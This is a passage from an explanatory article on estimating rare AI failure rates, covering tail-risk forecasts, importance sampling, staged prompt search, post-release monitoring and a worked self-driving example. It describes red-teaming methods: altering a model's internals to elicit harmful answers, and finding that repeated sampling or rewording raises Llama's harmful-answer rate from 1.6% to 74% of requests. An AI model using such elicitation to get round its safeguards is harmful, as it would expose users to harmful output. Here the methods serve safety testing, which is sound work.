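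A forecast can be too low because the test lacks a rare kind of input. If a sample of driving scenes contains no stopped bus, one cannot predict how the model will handle a stopped bus from a line fitted to the ordinary scenes. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. In an artificial game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

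Another approach makes failures more common on purpose, then corrects for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal signals to produce more harmful answers. They weighted each harmful answer by

probability in the original model / probability in the altered model

A failing answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 in the original model and 1 in 100 in the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, and the altered model must produce the same kinds of failure as the original.

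Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can be misleading. One version of Llama gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sampled one answer to each. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

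Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. Their program keeps the prompts with the worst results, generates similar ones and repeats this with a higher threshold. If 1 prompt in 10 passes at each of four stages, the overall probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The program needed as few as 200 tests. However, it used artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often these failures happen in real use.

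### Monitoring after release

A released system soon meets more rare situations than its developers could test. A self-driving fleet that meets 3,000 stopped buses a week will meet 30,000 in ten weeks. But the engineers must restart the count whenever they change the software in a way that could affect its behaviour around buses.

They also have to look for failures instead of waiting for complaints. If their review detects only half of all illegal passes, finding none in 30,000 encounters puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. They can reduce the number of missed passes by having people check a random sample of all encounters with stopped buses.

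Drug researchers also keep measuring risks after a medicine goes on sale. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in this population, so they added a comparison group. Similarly, a carmaker that wants to show its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers needs to know how often people drive past the same buses.

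Monitoring can also supply rare examples that nobody thought to collect. Engineers can add some of these to the training data and reserve others for the next test. They can also use a random sample to update the Good-Turing estimate of how often the system meets situations missing from their list. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response before release, including what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess the consequences and how to fix the problem.

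Jones and colleagues suggest also using their forecasts during release to estimate how much longer a model can operate at low risk, which could give developers time to act before a serious failure. Without such a warning, the first sign of a problem may be an injury, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### A worked decision

Suppose the engineers have tested the driving model on 6,000 independent scenes with a stopped bus, all kept out of training, and it has stopped every time. The upper limit on its failure rate is 5 in 10,000, but their target is 1 in 10,000. Once released, the fleet would meet 500 stopped buses a week. At the upper limit, the fleet would illegally pass one every four weeks on average.

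The engineers could restrict the operating domain by keeping the cars away from school-bus routes while the buses are running. If this reduces encounters to 25 a week, the same limit allows one illegal pass every 80 weeks. The restriction doesn't make the model better at handling each bus, so it works only if the company has accurate routes and timetables. Even then, some buses will appear at unexpected times.

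Meeting the original target takes another 24,000 scenes without a failure. The engineers can collect them with human drivers at the wheel, while the model records what it would have done. If 100 cars each meet ten stopped buses a day, collecting the scenes takes 24 school days. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 79% chance of handling all 24,000 without a failure.

Because the delay is so short, the engineers should not release the model without restrictions yet. If the model meets its other safety targets and the company accepts the remaining risk, they can release it with the restriction and collect the extra scenes in the meantime. They can lift the restriction if the model handles all of those scenes correctly and the scenes cover the conditions in which it will meet buses. If it fails on any of them, the engineers should keep the restriction, find the cause and test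 the corrected model on new scenes.

The decision would be different if the model had already failed twice in the first 6,000 scenes. The best estimate of its failure rate would then be 1 in 3,000, more than three times the target. Further testing would mainly make that estimate more precise, so the engineers should find the cause first and collect more training scenes if a shortage of them caused the failures.
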